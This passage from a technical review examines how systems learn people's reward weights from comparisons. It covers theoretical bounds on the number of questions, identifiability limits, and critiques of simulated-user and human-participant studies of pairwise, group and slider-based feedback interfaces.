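Finding the weights themselves takes more questions as the number of features grows and the permitted error shrinks. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that pairwise comparison needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions in the worst case, where d is the number of features and ε is the largest permitted error in the predicted utility of any outcome. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier.

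The proof counts possible sequences of answers. Imagine spreading candidate weights across the whole space, far enough apart that no single estimate is accurate enough for two of them. There is room for roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) candidates. (The exponent is d − 1 because the weights sum to 1.) Each candidate has to produce a different sequence of answers, since otherwise the method would return the same estimate for two candidates and be wrong about at least one. With three possible answers per question, Q questions allow at most 3^Q sequences, so

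3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1), which gives Q ≥ (d − 1) log₃(1/ε) + a constant

For six features and ε = 0.05, the main term is about 14 questions. Making the estimate ten times more accurate adds about 10 questions.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that comes close to this minimum, with on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions. In this paper, ε is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The method uses cutting planes to repeatedly halve the range of possible weights in one direction until it is no wider than 2ε/√(d−1), then moves to the next direction. After all d − 1 directions, this leaves a box whose centre is within ε of every point in it. With six features and ε = 0.05, the method needs five questions in each of five directions, or 25 questions. People in the heart-transplant study needed between 17 and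 74 questions with the hybrid method, for six weights and a similar target.

Halving each direction in turn, like other cutting-plane methods, requires options designed for each question and answers without errors. To handle errors, Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and take the majority answer. The number of repeats grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the gap in utility is only ε/√(d−1). With six features, ε = 0.05 and β = 5, p₀ is 0.528. The formula in their proof then gives more than 30,000 repeats of each question for 95% confidence in the result.

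That many repeats is guaranteed to be enough, but far fewer might do. Halving ε adds only about d − 1 questions when answers are perfect, but it roughly quadruples the number of repeats when answers are noisy. Repeating a question helps little if people remember their earlier answer. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, this method lost more accuracy to noise than any other they tested.

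The system also has to choose its own questions. Ge and colleagues show that a fixed source of pairs may never reveal the weights, even with unlimited error-free answers. For example, if one run in every pair is both faster and quieter, every customer with positive weights chooses it, whether a is 0.1 or 0.9.

### What the linear assumption buys

Under linear utility, one answer settles many other comparisons. A customer who once accepts 0.7 less quietness for 0.6 more speed would accept the same trade from any starting point. Answers can also be combined, so if A is better than B and C is better than D, then making the change from B to A together with the change from D to C is also an improvement.

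Without assumptions about the form of the utility function, finding the best of N options takes N − 1 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates at most one option. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) prove that if utility is linear, on the order of k log k log N comparisons are enough. Here k, which they call the conic dimension, measures how long a ranked list can get before its order must determine how some further option compares with the best.

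The reduction in the number of questions is large when options are combinations of many components. Going from 20 on/off components to 40 raises the number of combinations from about a million to about a trillion, but the bound on questions rises only about sixfold. The result does not limit computing time, which may still grow exponentially.

*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, by Weng and Zanuttini, proves a similar result for choosing a policy. While planning, their algorithm asks a tutor to compare two sequences of rewards, but only when it needs the answer to continue. The number of questions it asks before finding the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

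Without the assumption that utility is linear, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with d. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people, when the system assumes only that utility is *monotone*, meaning that improving a feature never makes an outcome worse.

A simpler case with one person shows why. With 20 features, there are 184,756 possible outcomes that have the same positive score on exactly ten features and zero on the rest. None is at least as good as another on every feature, so knowing that utility is monotone doesn't help rank them. If the person likes only one of these outcomes and is indifferent among the others, each comparison checks two, and finding the right one could take about 92,000 questions.

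Few people have preferences that strange, so a realistic model might need far fewer questions than this worst case. But linearity reduces the number of questions only if people value each extra unit of a feature equally. A customer may care a lot about making a loud robot tolerable, for example, but very little about making a quiet one silent.

### The best set to recommend and the best set to ask about

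If the goal is only to recommend a good behaviour, the system doesn't need precise weights. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, define the value of a set of options as a recommendation to be the expected utility of the option the person picks from it, and its value as a question to be the expected utility of the best single option the system can recommend after the answer. They prove that when people answer without error, the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best one to ask about.

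For the delivery robot, suppose a is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. If the system asks no questions, it should recommend the steady pace, which is worth 0.70.

| Pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Creep and sprint | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Steady pace and sprint | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Creep and steady pace | 0.747 | 0.747 |

The pair of steady pace and sprint illustrates the proof. If the customer picks the steady pace, a must be 0.2 or 0.5, and the system recommends the creep, which averages 0.72 at those weights. If the customer picks the sprint, the system recommends the sprint. Replacing each option with the recommendation it leads to gives a new pair, creep and sprint. A customer who can choose freely from this new pair does at least as well as one who must accept the system's recommendation. The same replacement therefore turns any set used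 as a question into a set that is at least as valuable when used as a recommendation as the original was when used as a question.

In the other direction, a set is always worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the system can recommend whatever the person picks. The highest values for the two uses are therefore equal.

The options with the highest individual scores don't generally form the best set to show, as Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*. In this example, the steady pace and creeping have the highest expected utilities, but showing creeping and sprinting is better for both purposes.

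The theorem also saves computing time. In their test with 506 options, an exact search took two weeks to find the best question but two days to find the best recommendation. Repeatedly adding the option that helps most took less than a second. With error-free answers, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best set's value, a guarantee that *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also uses.

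Noise weakens the result. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that it still holds for sets of up to a given size if every wrong option has the same small chance of being picked. Under the Boltzmann model, the best pair to recommend may fall short of the best question by up to 0.279/β. In the delivery example, the guarantee is of little use at β = 5, because this bound is 0.056 and the best question adds only 0.053.

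The theorem also applies only one question ahead. It covers cases where a person picks one option from a set, but not choices between two whole groups.

### What no number of comparisons can reveal

Some uncertainty would remain even if people answered every possible question. Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons of complete runs leave unknown. The most obvious gap is the reward for situations that no run can reach. If the delivery robot works in a district without canals, comparing its runs can't show how bad it would be to fall into one. This would matter if the robot were moved to a district with canals.

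Comparisons can also miss bonuses that cancel out. Suppose a reward function adds 1 whenever the robot enters a park and subtracts 1 whenever it leaves. If every run starts and ends outside the park, and later steps count as much as earlier ones, these changes cancel and every run keeps its original score. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a value h(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

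r′ = r + γh(s′) − h(s)

where γ is the factor by which the system discounts later steps. Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can mislead anyone who inspects the reward and concludes that the customer likes parks. Comparing short clips would reveal the bonus, because a clip can end inside the park.

Error-free comparisons have a further limitation when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a customer ranks a successful sprint above the steady pace and the steady pace above a crash. That ranking doesn't settle whether sprinting is worth a 5% risk of crashing. The system could ask about the gamble directly, or it could use the customer's mistakes, since under the Boltzmann model the frequency of wrong answers indicates how much two options differ in reward. Noisy comparisons can therefore provide more information than perfect ones, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this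 requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly.

A fixed list of features removes much of this ambiguity, but not when two features always change together. Suppose each extra unit of speed adds one unit of battery use. A customer with weights of 0.5 on speed and −0.2 on battery use gives the same answers as one with weights of 0.4 and −0.1, because an extra unit of speed has a net value of 0.3 to both. If a new motor uses less power, the two customers may want different speeds, but their earlier answers don't distinguish them.

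### Time, fatigue and changing preferences

These results assume that every question takes equally long to answer. A ranking of four runs can carry 4.6 times as much information as a choice between two, but it saves time only if it takes less than 4.6 times as long. Comparing two groups of eight videos may require watching 16 clips and yields at most 1 bit. The bounds also leave out the time spent learning a display and waiting for the computer to prepare the next question.

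The proofs also assume that people stay equally reliable throughout. If a tired person's error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the most that one answer can convey falls from 0.71 bits to 0.19. A method that asks more questions but keeps them easy might then do better than one that asks close to the theoretical minimum number.

People's preferences may also change as they answer. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while making decisions, and they call the idea of an underlying utility a methodological convenience. A customer who starts out wanting speed may care more about quietness after watching several noisy runs. A cutting-plane method may already have ruled out the weights that match this new preference.

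## Tests with simulated users

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulated users, which are programs that answer queries in place of people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for using them. Collecting real answers takes too long when there are many algorithms to compare, and a person's true reward function is not available to check the result against. With a simulated user, the researcher writes a reward function and hides it from the learning system. The program uses this function to answer thousands of queries in seconds, and the researcher can then score the trained agent on it.

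The simplest simulated user always picks the behaviour with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues consider this unrealistic and add five others. One follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one calls close pairs equal, and one pays more attention to the end of each clip. They used these simulated users to test two ways of training a reward model on four simulated robot tasks. Both methods worked fairly well when the answers were correct but often did badly with users that could answer wrongly. On a hard four-legged walking task, the robot learned more from users that skipped poor pairs or called close ones equal than from the simplest user, which always picked one of the two clips.

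Comparisons of synthetic and human answers have given mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that in most of their robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as perfect synthetic ones. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better, apparently because people were told to prefer robots that stood upright, which made the task easier to learn. Each human result came from one run, and each synthetic result was an average of five. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one rival method did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones, while two other methods did about equally well with both. It advises against treating scripted and human answers as interchangeable.

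### Searching for a point on a map

Shi and colleagues tested the idea behind Interactive Reward Tuning without a robot. They placed 200 random points on a plane, each representing a behaviour, and chose one as the target. The utility of every other point was 1 minus its normalised distance from the target. In their method, the simulated user searches from the top down, at each step keeping whichever of two clusters has the higher average utility. They compared this with three query types from Zintgraf and colleagues, in which a statistical model estimates the utility of points the user hasn't judged. They repeated each test 50 times, with new points each time.

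| Query type | Utility after about 15 queries, threshold noise | Utility after about 15 queries, Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between clusters | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| Favourite and groups | 0.934 | 0.919 |

These gaps are easier to interpret as distances from the target, where they look larger. Under threshold noise, the cluster method's final distance was about a third smaller than pairwise comparison's (0.046 against 0.071). Under the Boltzmann model, it was more than two-thirds smaller (0.028 against 0.096).

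The test favours clusters because the same map defines both the clusters and the user's preferences. Two points can't differ in utility by more than the distance between them, so every tight cluster contains behaviours of similar value, which makes a top-down search safe. Real maps don't guarantee this. For example, two delivery runs might be almost identical except that the robot brushes against a pedestrian in one of them. They would be close together on a map of the robot's movements, but a customer would value them very differently.

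The simulated user also had access to the average utility of each cluster, however large. At the first step, a person would have to estimate the averages of two clusters containing 200 behaviours between them, probably from a few sample videos. Utility peaked at a target and depended on distance from it, so the system never had to infer any reward weights. A linear reward has no peak on its features and keeps rising in one direction.

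Shi and colleagues counted queries rather than minutes, but some types of query take much more work than others. In a pairwise query, the user compares one new item with the previous winner. In a ranking query, the user inserts one new item into an ordered list, so 15 queries put 16 items in order, which can take nearly 50 two-way decisions. A cluster query may require the user to explore half the map.

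The pairwise method may also have been a weak baseline. Over fifteen pairwise queries, the user sees 16 points. If distances are normalised by the diagonal of a square map, a user who picked the best of 16 random points without error would score about 0.91 on average. This is slightly more than pairwise comparison scored under the Boltzmann model.

It is also hard to tell how reliable the Boltzmann users were. Shi and colleagues list β values of 0.1, 0.8 and 1. If β directly multiplied utilities between 0 and 1, even the most reliable users would pick the better cluster at most 73% of the time, and a chain of such choices would rarely end near the target. A score of 0.972 suggests that the simulation rescaled the utilities in a way the paper doesn't describe.

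### Groups chosen with the true rewards in view

Kompatscher and colleagues trained agents on six tasks, with five random seeds each, and compared three simulated users. The first judged pairs of behaviours, and the second judged pairs of groups with up to eight behaviours in each. For both, the system chose queries on which its reward models disagreed. The third user represented a person exploring the display and chose its own groups. All three judged behaviours by their true rewards plus random noise, and the two that compared groups skipped a comparison if the groups overlapped too much.

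| Task | Pairs | Groups chosen by the system | Groups chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

The numbers are average final rewards, and higher is better. The exploring user beat pairwise comparison on every task, but only by about 1% on the last two. On HalfCheetah and Walker, the gains were large, but the exploring user's results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation exceeded the average.

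To combine the tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. On this scale, the exploring user's average was 69% higher than the pairwise user's (p = 0.009). The average for groups chosen by the system was 41% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale, so the significance test is more informative than the 69% figure. For example, a score of 0.34 is 70% higher than a score of 0.20, but if the zero moved so that both scores rose by 1, the same gap would be 12%.

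The three users also produced different amounts of training data, averaging 400 labels from pairs, 690 from the exploring user and 1,209 from groups chosen by the system. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with the same number of labels for each. Groups chosen by the system now scored −0.003, significantly below the 0.582 for pairs. The exploring user scored 0.920, significantly better than groups chosen by the system but not pairs (p = 0.078).

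Kompatscher and colleagues point out that the equal limit on labels is unrealistic, because the purpose of comparing groups is to get more labels from each answer. Under the limit, a user who compares groups gives fewer answers, since each one can supply several labels. The result therefore suggests that a derived label is worth less than a direct one, as one would expect when several labels come from a single judgement. It doesn't show that a group answer is worth less than a pairwise answer.

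The exploring user also had the advantage of choosing groups by comparing their true average returns, and it spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviours to the best. The pairwise user had to accept whatever pairs the reward models selected. Kompatscher and colleagues reason that a person exploring the display can see which behaviours are better, information the reward models lack. That is plausible, but a person sees this imperfectly and only after opening the videos. The experiment has no user that chooses its own pairs using the true returns, so it can't separate the benefit of comparing groups from the benefit of using the true returns to choose queries.

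The noise model also helps groups. The group users made slightly fewer mistakes than the pairwise user, which Kompatscher and colleagues attribute to errors on individual behaviours partly cancelling out. If the errors are independent, averaging over eight behaviours reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8. But a person who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake about all eight, and averaging would not correct that.

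### Turning answers into seconds

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring effort by estimating human time. They tested CLRVis on three tasks: moving a robot arm to a fixed dot, making a cheetah stand on its head, and curling a swimmer into a horseshoe. Their simulated user ran a clustering algorithm on the map and removed clusters that were too small or too varied. It then picked clusters spaced evenly from lowest to highest average reward and ranked them correctly by that average. Some derived labels were still wrong because the clusters were mixed.

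For the pairwise method, the simulated user compared single states and always answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each comparison took three seconds. For CLRVis, they used the average time a real person took to rank clusters over a few rounds.

| Task | Time for single-state comparisons to reach their best result | Time for CLRVis to reach the same result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
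| Robot arm | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 2.5 |
| Cheetah | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 6.9 |

On the swimmer task, both methods quickly came close to the best possible result. Zhang and colleagues had expected error-free comparisons to match or overtake CLRVis given enough time, but the comparisons stayed slightly behind.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the three-second figure, which Zhang and colleagues took from the lower end of the times Christiano and colleagues reported for pairs of video clips. Comparing two still images may be quicker. The arm task took 1,115 comparisons, so CLRVis would lose its advantage there if people needed less than about 1.2 seconds per pair. The break-even point on the cheetah task is about 0.4 seconds, so that result is much less sensitive to the assumed time. Neither estimate includes the time needed to learn the display.

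Zhang and colleagues also ran CLRVis with a real person on two of the tasks, with three seeds each. On the arm task, the person and the simulated user did about equally well. On the swimmer task, the person did better, but only because one simulated run went badly. The researchers didn't repeat the cheetah task with a person because it would have taken too long, so the largest time saving was measured only with a simulated user. On the other two tasks, the person tested only CLRVis, not the single-state comparisons.

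### Six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback on ten tasks, mostly simulated robots and driving. For each type, they generated five datasets of 10,000 answers. The simulated user produced all the answers from the true reward or from policies trained on it:

- Ratings gave each 50-step clip a whole number from 1 to 10, based on its true return.
- Comparisons picked the clip with the higher return and left out close pairs.
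- Demonstrations and corrections came from the best policies trained on the true reward.
- Descriptions stated the average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions.
- Descriptive preferences said which of two such clusters was better.

The two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. But a description contained much more detail than a rating, because it gave an unrounded reward for a small cluster of moments instead of compressing 50 steps into one of ten values. With 10,000 clusters, the system had almost direct access to the reward function. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people and suggest that displays like CLRVis might help. Even 10,000 simple comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours at three to five seconds each.

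Metz and colleagues then added noise to the true rewards before generating the answers. The noise harmed reward models trained on descriptions least, and made those trained on ratings and comparisons noticeably worse. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences. How the feedback types rank depends on how much noise each received. The noise was scaled to be comparable across types, but people may be far less reliable at scoring a cluster than at choosing between two clips. Metz and colleagues recommend fitting the noise to measurements from human experiments.

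Combining all six types by averaging their reward models matched the best single type on HalfCheetah but did no better than the average type on Walker.

They also found that a learned reward that closely matched the true one did not reliably produce a good agent. On Ant, the match was close but the agents performed poorly, while on a humanoid task the match was weaker but the agents did nearly as well as an expert policy. Researchers who measure only the match between rewards, as Tung and colleagues did in their simulations of CRED, may therefore reach different conclusions from those who train an agent and measure its performance.

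### Pairwise algorithms with known weights

Before their study of heart-transplant policies, Zilberstein and colleagues chose an algorithm by testing candidates on simulated users. For each level of accuracy, they drew 20 random sets of six weights and allowed up to 250 questions. Random questions never reached the required accuracy within that limit. Cutting planes alone needed up to about 50 questions, roughly half as many as sieving alone. The hybrid of the two needed fewer still, only slightly more than the method of Ge and colleagues.

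These users answered perfectly. To test the effect of errors, Zilberstein and colleagues added a random amount between −δ and δ to the utility of one option in each pair. At δ = 0.1, the largest value they tested, a user chooses wrongly a quarter of the time when the options' utilities differ by 0.05, and never when they differ by more than 0.1. The hybrid's advantage over Ge and colleagues' method in this test therefore shows that it tolerates errors between similar options better. The test doesn't cover careless clicks on easy questions, which could do more damage to any method that permanently discards options.

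Real participants needed about 40 questions, as the simulation predicted. But the algorithm stops when its remaining uncertainty is small enough, whether or not the answers reflect what a person wants. A similar number of questions is therefore only weak evidence of similar accuracy.

### Accurate predictions from inaccurate weights

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, ran a simpler test of whether pairwise choices reveal the weights behind them. They work on image generation, but their reward has the same linear form. It is a weighted sum of five scores for each image: how well it matches the caption, how attractive it is, how colourful it is, and two general predictions of what people prefer. Five simulated users with known weights each judged 100 pairs of images without error, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices with the Bradley–Terry model. They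 repeated this three times with different images.

The table shows the cosine similarity between the fitted and true weights. The third column gives the similarity for equal weights, a baseline that requires no questions to the user.

| User's true weights | Similarity of fitted weights | Similarity of equal weights | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.869 | 1.000 | 90.0% |
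| Fairly even, first user | 0.870 | 0.992 | 90.7% |
| Fairly even, second user | 0.883 | 0.969 | 88.7% |
| Mostly on two scores | 0.990 | 0.742 | 91.0% |
| Uneven, with one small weight | 0.939 | 0.868 | 90.7% |

For three of the five users, assuming equal weights would have been more accurate than learning from 100 perfect answers. For the second user with fairly even weights, the true values were 0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.22, but the average fitted values were 0.17, 0.00, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.44. The fit gave no weight to the user's second concern and doubled the weight of the fifth.

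A likely reason is that the scores overlap, much as speed and battery use do for the delivery robot. The two general predictions come from similar models trained on human choices. The pairs also came from an existing collection, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues could construct each pair to test whatever was still uncertain. A similarity of 0.87 corresponds to an error of about 0.51 on their scale, about ten times their target of 0.05.

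Despite these errors, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of the users' choices between new images. The test images came from the same collection, so the scores overlapped in the same way. The errors would matter more if a system used the weights to create something new. An image generator that maximised the learned reward for the second user with fairly even weights would give one score twice the weight that the user gives it.

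### Where the assumptions decide the winner

The simulation results are most consistent for pairwise comparison. When answers are correct and the system can design its own questions, a few dozen questions are enough to find six weights, while even 250 random questions may not be. Choosing questions well can also help when training a reward model. On the four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues got better results by asking about pairs on which the model was uncertain than by choosing pairs at random, even though their simulated user judged more of the uncertain pairs equal. They found that the effect of such design choices varied by task.

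The case for groups is weaker because, in all three tests that favour them, the simulated user judged or selected groups using true values that a real person would have to estimate. Only Kompatscher and colleagues directly tested selecting groups without those values. When the system chose the groups, groups did not significantly beat pairs, and they did significantly worse with equal numbers of labels.

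A fairer simulation would give the pairwise user the same freedom and knowledge as the group user. It would also make the group user judge each cluster from a few sampled videos, with some errors that affect the whole cluster, and count the time both users spend watching every clip. If the group method still did better over a realistic range of errors and viewing times, the result would be much more convincing. These changes don't require human participants, although researchers would need human data to choose realistic error rates and viewing times.

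Simulations also help researchers decide which methods to test on people. Tung and colleagues left one rival method out of their human study because, in simulation, it had performed about as well as a simpler version. This saves participants' time but requires assuming that the two methods would also perform similarly with human answers.

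## Experiments with human participants

Unlike simulated users, which are programmed with a value for every behaviour, people have to watch the recordings and decide what they prefer. Researchers test them in two quite different ways. In an *assigned-goal study*, they tell participants what to prefer, for example that a delivery robot should keep off asphalt, and mark their answers against that rule. This shows whether people can use a tool to convey a goal they were given, but not whether the tool would help a customer who hasn't yet decided how much noise to accept for a faster delivery.

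Researchers can't check people's own preferences against a correct answer, because nobody else can say that a customer who picks the sprint chose wrongly. They rely instead on indirect checks, such as predicting a person's answers to new questions or asking the same question twice. People can pass these checks and still leave something out, since a person who never notices the robot's power use will ignore it consistently.

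### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Kompatscher and colleagues tested their tree of behaviours on ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each participant taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once with the tree and once with ordinary pairwise comparisons, in an order that varied between participants. The explicit goal was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and if two robots were roughly tied on that, the one with the higher centre was better. After 30 minutes of practice covering both tools, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool.

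| | Pairwise comparison | Tree of behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels in 21 minutes | (baseline) | 86.7% more |
| Labels that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The label count includes derived labels, so participants didn't necessarily answer more questions with the tree. They produced 91% more correct labels and 58% more wrong ones in the same time.

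The error rates are hard to compare directly. The pairwise tool picked pairs on which its reward models disagreed, whereas people using the tree could pick groups that differed obviously. Easier comparisons would lower the error rate even if people's judgement were no better. However, a correct judgement about two mixed groups still produces some wrong labels, so people using the tree may have judged more accurately than the 10.8% error rate suggests.

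The tree led to the better robot in seven of the ten cases, and to the four best robots overall. If the two tools were equally good, one of them would still win at least seven times out of ten in about a third of such studies. Kompatscher and colleagues say they cannot claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, puts the improvement at up to 60% and adds that the number of test subjects was limited.

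The result fits the simulations on this robot. With each tool, people reached about half the reward that simulated users reached, so the relative advantage was similar. However, the training runs may have differed in length.

It is less clear which part of the tool helped. Kompatscher and colleagues told participants to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time, and participants found their own comparisons only about a third of the time. In the simulations, groups that the system chose had no significant advantage over pairs, but the benefit appeared when the user chose. A study in which some people only accept suggestions and others only explore would separate the two effects.

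### Choosing a magazine cover

Chen and colleagues tested Active-MoSH, in which people move targets and limits, on 21 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers chose AI-generated photographs for the cover of an educational magazine, following briefs that each asked for a particular balance between realism and vivid colour. Every worker used four methods, each on a separate brief: Active-MoSH, pairwise comparison, ranking all the images on screen, and ranking only some of them. They continued until an image seemed to match the brief, then chose one from all the images they had seen.

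After two rounds, moving bounds had led to better images than pairwise comparison or full ranking (adjusted p = 0.05 for both). The difference from partial ranking was not significant (p = 0.07). All three p-values are close to the usual cut-off, so they are weak evidence that moving bounds beats pairwise comparison but not partial ranking.

The comparison also favours moving bounds. An Active-MoSH session begins with a target and a limit for each goal, so with realism and colour as the goals, the system has four numbers before it shows the first image. The score is based on the best image shown so far, which gives a method that shows several images per round more chances than one that shows two. This can't fully explain the result, because full ranking also shows several images and did worse. But comparing methods by number of rounds also ignores any difference in work between making two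 clicks and setting several sliders.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether people felt confident enough to stop. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy than each of the alternatives. As a second measure, the researchers divided the round in which a good image first appeared by the round in which the person stopped. Someone who sees a good image in round 4 and stops in round 5 scores 0.8, while someone who sees one in round 2 and stops in round 4 scores only 0.5, despite finding the image and finishing sooner. The measure shows how promptly people stop after a good image appears, but a method scores lower for finding one early if the person looks around afterwards.

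On this measure, Active-MoSH had no significant advantage at first. In a further experiment, participants used it four times in a row, and their fourth attempt averaged 0.82, significantly above the scores for the other methods. The other methods' scores came from people using each method for the first time, so practice could account for some of the gap. A fairer comparison is between Active-MoSH with and without C-MoSH, the part that looks for good options just outside the person's limits. Removing C-MoSH lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.62 (p = 0.04), which suggests that people stop sooner when the system has already checked for options they might be missing.

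### One expert and three past radiotherapy cases

The same team then tried a much more serious task, planning internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Using data from three past patients, an expert balanced the dose to the tumour against the dose to five healthy regions. The expert had 30 minutes per attempt to match the plan that clinicians had approved at the time. Ordinary manual planning takes 30 to 60 minutes.

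The expert's plans scored 1.11 with Active-MoSH and between 0.80 and 0.82 with pairwise comparison and the two kinds of ranking, where 1 means as good as the approved plan on average. For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigrays. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays. With pairwise comparison, the expert struggled to improve on 89.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 556.3 centigrays. This coverage is below the 90% minimum that Chen and colleagues use as an example of a strict limit.

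The difference is large enough to matter medically, and it makes sense for this task because a planner who knows that coverage must stay above 90% can enter that number, whereas with pairwise comparison the system has to infer it from choices. But the result comes from one person's work on three cases. Someone who plans the same case with several methods also learns about the case as they go, so the order of the methods could affect the scores.

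Chen and colleagues score a new plan by dividing its result on each of the six objectives by the approved plan's result, then averaging the six ratios. If the approved plan scores 0.2 on one organ and the new plan scores 0.3, that organ alone raises the average by 0.08. The score needs careful interpretation because the average can exceed 1 even when the new plan is worse on other objectives. It also weights the objectives equally, which doesn't reflect any clinician's priorities.

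### Asking better pairs

Researchers can also keep pairwise comparison but improve the options people are shown. Tung and colleagues tested CRED, which plans the best run for each of several guesses about a person's weights and alters the surroundings to make the differences between those runs clearer. They recruited 25 people on a university campus and assigned them two goals: a robot arm carrying coffee should not pass over electronics, and a delivery robot should avoid asphalt. Participants answered only six questions per task.

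The researchers compared CRED with two other ways of generating pairs. One used random runs in randomly altered environments, and the other used runs from a policy trained on the current best guess of the reward, with some random exploration. The table shows the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards for each method.

| Source of the pairs | Coffee task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
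| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random runs, random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All these differences from CRED were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. A few participants had unusually poor results on the coffee task, perhaps because they hadn't followed the instructions.

On the delivery task, random runs in random surroundings did at least as well as CRED with simulated users, but clearly worse than CRED with people. Random runs don't have to reach the destination, and participants found them harder to interpret. Simulated users don't have this difficulty because they read the exact features of any run.

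The goals given to participants were less precise than the reward weights used to score their answers. On the delivery task, the weights made asphalt 2.5 times as bad as grass. Participants were told to avoid asphalt and that crossing grass might use more energy, but not how to weigh one against the other. A participant who accepted a long detour over grass could score lower despite reading the instructions reasonably. All three methods were scored against the same weights, so the comparison between them stands, but a correlation of 0.78 doesn't necessarily mean that people answered badly.

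This problem affects assigned-goal studies in general, because a goal described in words rarely determines the weights. Researchers can state the weights, but then the participant only has to do arithmetic. If they give only a scenario, the researchers have to choose the weights themselves when they score the answers.

### Half the answers, the same number of videos

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, people answered comparisons for five household-robot scenarios, and judges then chose between a run made for one of these scenarios and a run made for a different one. Judges picked the run made for the scenario 65% of the time when its weights came from 25 choices between groups of two runs, and 55.2% of the time when they came from 50 pairwise choices.

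The paper describes this as a 17.8% improvement, but that is the relative difference between the win rates, and the absolute difference is just under 10 percentage points. People using groups gave half as many answers but still watched 100 runs, the same number as with pairwise comparison, because each group question contains four runs and each pairwise question two. A third version, which used 10 choices between groups of five and again showed 100 runs, had a win rate of 58.8%.

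The table of win rates does not include the number of judges or a margin of error. By the usual standards, a study would need about 390 judgements per method to detect a gap of this size reliably. A judge who compares every scenario's run with the other four makes 20 judgements, so the study would need about 20 judges.

The pairwise result is also odd. Its weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.36 to the experts' weights, lower than equal weights would score. Hwang and colleagues also report an index of how concentrated the weights were, which for pairwise comparison was 0.800 at every sample size from 10 to 500 answers. An ordinary Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is exactly 0.8 when one of five objectives has all the weight.

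The fitting method could produce this result without any help from the participants. The formula fixes the sum of the weights at 1 and has no separate number β for reliability. When two runs have similar scores, the log-probability of an answer is then almost a straight-line function of the weights:

log P(A over B | w) ≈ −log 2 + ½ w·(Φ_A − Φ_B)

A linear function of weights that sum to 1 reaches its maximum at a corner, where one objective gets all the weight. More answers would help the system pick the right corner, which may be why the similarity rose to 0.90 after 500 pairwise choices. The group method adds constraints that rule out parts of the weight space, which can keep it away from the wrong corners. If this explanation is correct, part of the group method's advantage comes from how the researchers fitted the pairwise answers, and a better way of fitting the same 50 answers might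 close much of the gap.

### A pairwise screen that points out details

*FARPLS* (2024) tests an interface for pairwise comparison that draws attention to details people might miss, while leaving them free to apply their own standards. 42 participants watched pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it elsewhere, and said which they preferred. Half saw only the two videos and a progress bar. The other half could also jump to key moments, such as a collision, and saw charts of any feature on which a run was unusual. This second group's system also started with pairs that differed widely, and suggested a break when answers became inconsistent.

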